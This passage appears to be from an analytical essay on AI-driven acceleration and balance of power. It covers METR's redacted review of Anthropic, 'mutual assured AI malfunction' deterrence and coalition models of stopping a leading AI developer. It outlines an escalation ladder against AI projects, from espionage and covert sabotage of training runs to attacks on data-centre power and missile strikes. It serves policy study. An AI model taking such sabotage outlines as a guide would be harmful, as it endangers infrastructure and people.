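*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) questions the evidence. Anthropic commissioned METR's report and removed the most useful evidence from it, about two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny, and disclosed the redactions. But outsiders cannot check the judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration, so that judgement is less well supported than the doubling in the index.

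Faster research also takes time to increase a state's power. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who note that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. A state with much better AI may have to wait years for better submarines, though it could use better hacking tools almost at once.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A coalition that wants to keep a leader below half has to outweigh it, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a threat that a weaker rival could make alone. Under *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect a rival to disable its project before it succeeds. The name recalls nuclear mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have reason to act whether or not the leader can control its AI, because both cases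 threaten their survival.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe attacks. The first is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary and that the standoff already exists by default.

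The threat is credible only if rivals can see the project, reach it and act in time. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that rivals can see it, because they think one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But finding a project is easier than telling how fast it is improving, and METR could not narrow this down much even with access to private data. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). If insiders can be unsure whether a project has crossed a threshold, a foreign government will often be unsure too.

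Ord's proposal to require leading developers to report their generation times would help. So would inspections by AI systems, which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. These systems would examine a site's code and report only whether it kept to the agreed limits, so no human inspector would learn the site's secrets. The inspections could also distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers.

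Rivals can easily attack an AI project while it depends on a few huge data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues note that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave no obvious building to attack.

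Compounding growth matters most for its effect on warning time. In the first example, rivals have 22 months before actor 1 passes half. If they need six months to notice its faster growth and another six to prepare, they still have ten months to act. In the accelerating example, they have less than three months, which is too little time to notice the faster growth.

The delay an attack causes also depends on growth. Suppose sabotage halts actor 1 for six months while the others keep growing by 60 per cent a year. If actor 1 normally doubles every year, the attack postpones its predominance by 19 months, because it must also make up the ground it lost. If it normally grows tenfold a year, the same attack postpones its predominance by only seven and a half months. Rivals must therefore attack a faster-growing leader more often to hold it back.

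Covert sabotage is also weak as a deterrent because a hidden attack cannot easily serve as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which helps to hide an attack. But a leader that blames a software fault will repair it and continue, without learning that anyone is prepared to stop it. Deterrence requires the leader to know this, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge.

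More rivals make the threat stronger and the standoff more dangerous. Any one of them can attack, so the leader has to convince all of them that its project is acceptable. If each rival has a 10 per cent chance per year of attacking by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 10 per cent with one rival, 19 per cent with two and 34 per cent with four. Rivals may also fail to carry out the threat, because each waits for another to risk retaliation.

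### Why states might not start a preventive war

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the programme, and experts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless.

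They think it is unclear whether the United States and China are racing, and a state that doesn't believe it is in a race has less reason to fear losing one. In public, China does not clearly speak or act as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports.

These reasons weaken as evidence of danger grows. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves at an accelerating rate. To keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, a government might then accept some danger of nuclear war, as Washington did in 1962 over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The danger could also appear first in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes.

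The doubters have some historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither country was attacked, and both built their arsenals. The paper's example of a covert attack that did happen is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

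If a leader's growth accelerates gradually, its rivals may go through a period in which attacking seems unjustified, then a much shorter one in which it seems urgent. They would also know that the leader could not commit in advance to restraint once it was stronger.

### Whether the no-predominance result carries over

In the 1987 model, actors who look ahead always stop a rising actor before it has more than half of all resources. This result also depends on resources being transferable and on a coalition forming as soon as its members would gain from it.

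**Foresight.** In Niou and Ordeshook's model, actors know the growth rate. AI rivals have to infer it from indexes with arbitrary scales, and developers have good reason to hide it. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster. More data would not fully solve the problem, since Ord shows that one cannot tell from returns over a finite period whether growth will eventually explode. Rivals can still measure how far the leader is from holding half of total resources and prepare for a range of growth rates.

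**Transferable resources.** In the model, a rising actor can reassure the others by giving away some of its resources. An actor can sell or hand over chips, but when growth rates differ, a single transfer only delays the point at which the rising actor passes half of the total. If the three actors' resources are (40, 35, 25) and actor 1 gives 5 units to actor 2, actor 1 passes half after 2.8 years instead of 1.8. To keep its share at 40 per cent, it would have to hand over 12 per cent of its resources at the end of every year.

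Sharing the method behind the faster growth would work better. Actor 1 would still have the method, and if the others could then also double every year, its share would stay the same. But Epoch AI's experiment suggests that knowing a method is not always enough to apply it. Sharing could also speed up everyone's progress towards systems that nobody can control.

**Time to form a coalition.** At the start of the first example, actors 2 and 3 have 60 units to actor 1's 40, so they can hold it to a draw even if disagreements and poor coordination waste a third of their strength. After a year they have 96 units to its 80 and can waste no more than a sixth. After 22 months, actor 1 is stronger than the two combined, even if they waste nothing. Allies who expect to negotiate for a year therefore have to start while the leader still looks easy to contain.

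Because a government needs no partners, it can act faster against a company in its own country than an alliance of rival companies can. Some AI company leaders may welcome government limits. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki of OpenAI called for mandatory safety rules in September.

No such authority exists between the United States and China. If compute is the measure, the crossing has already happened, so the formula gives a negative time. In that case, China's safety depends largely on whether American AI could ever make China's nuclear weapons useless.
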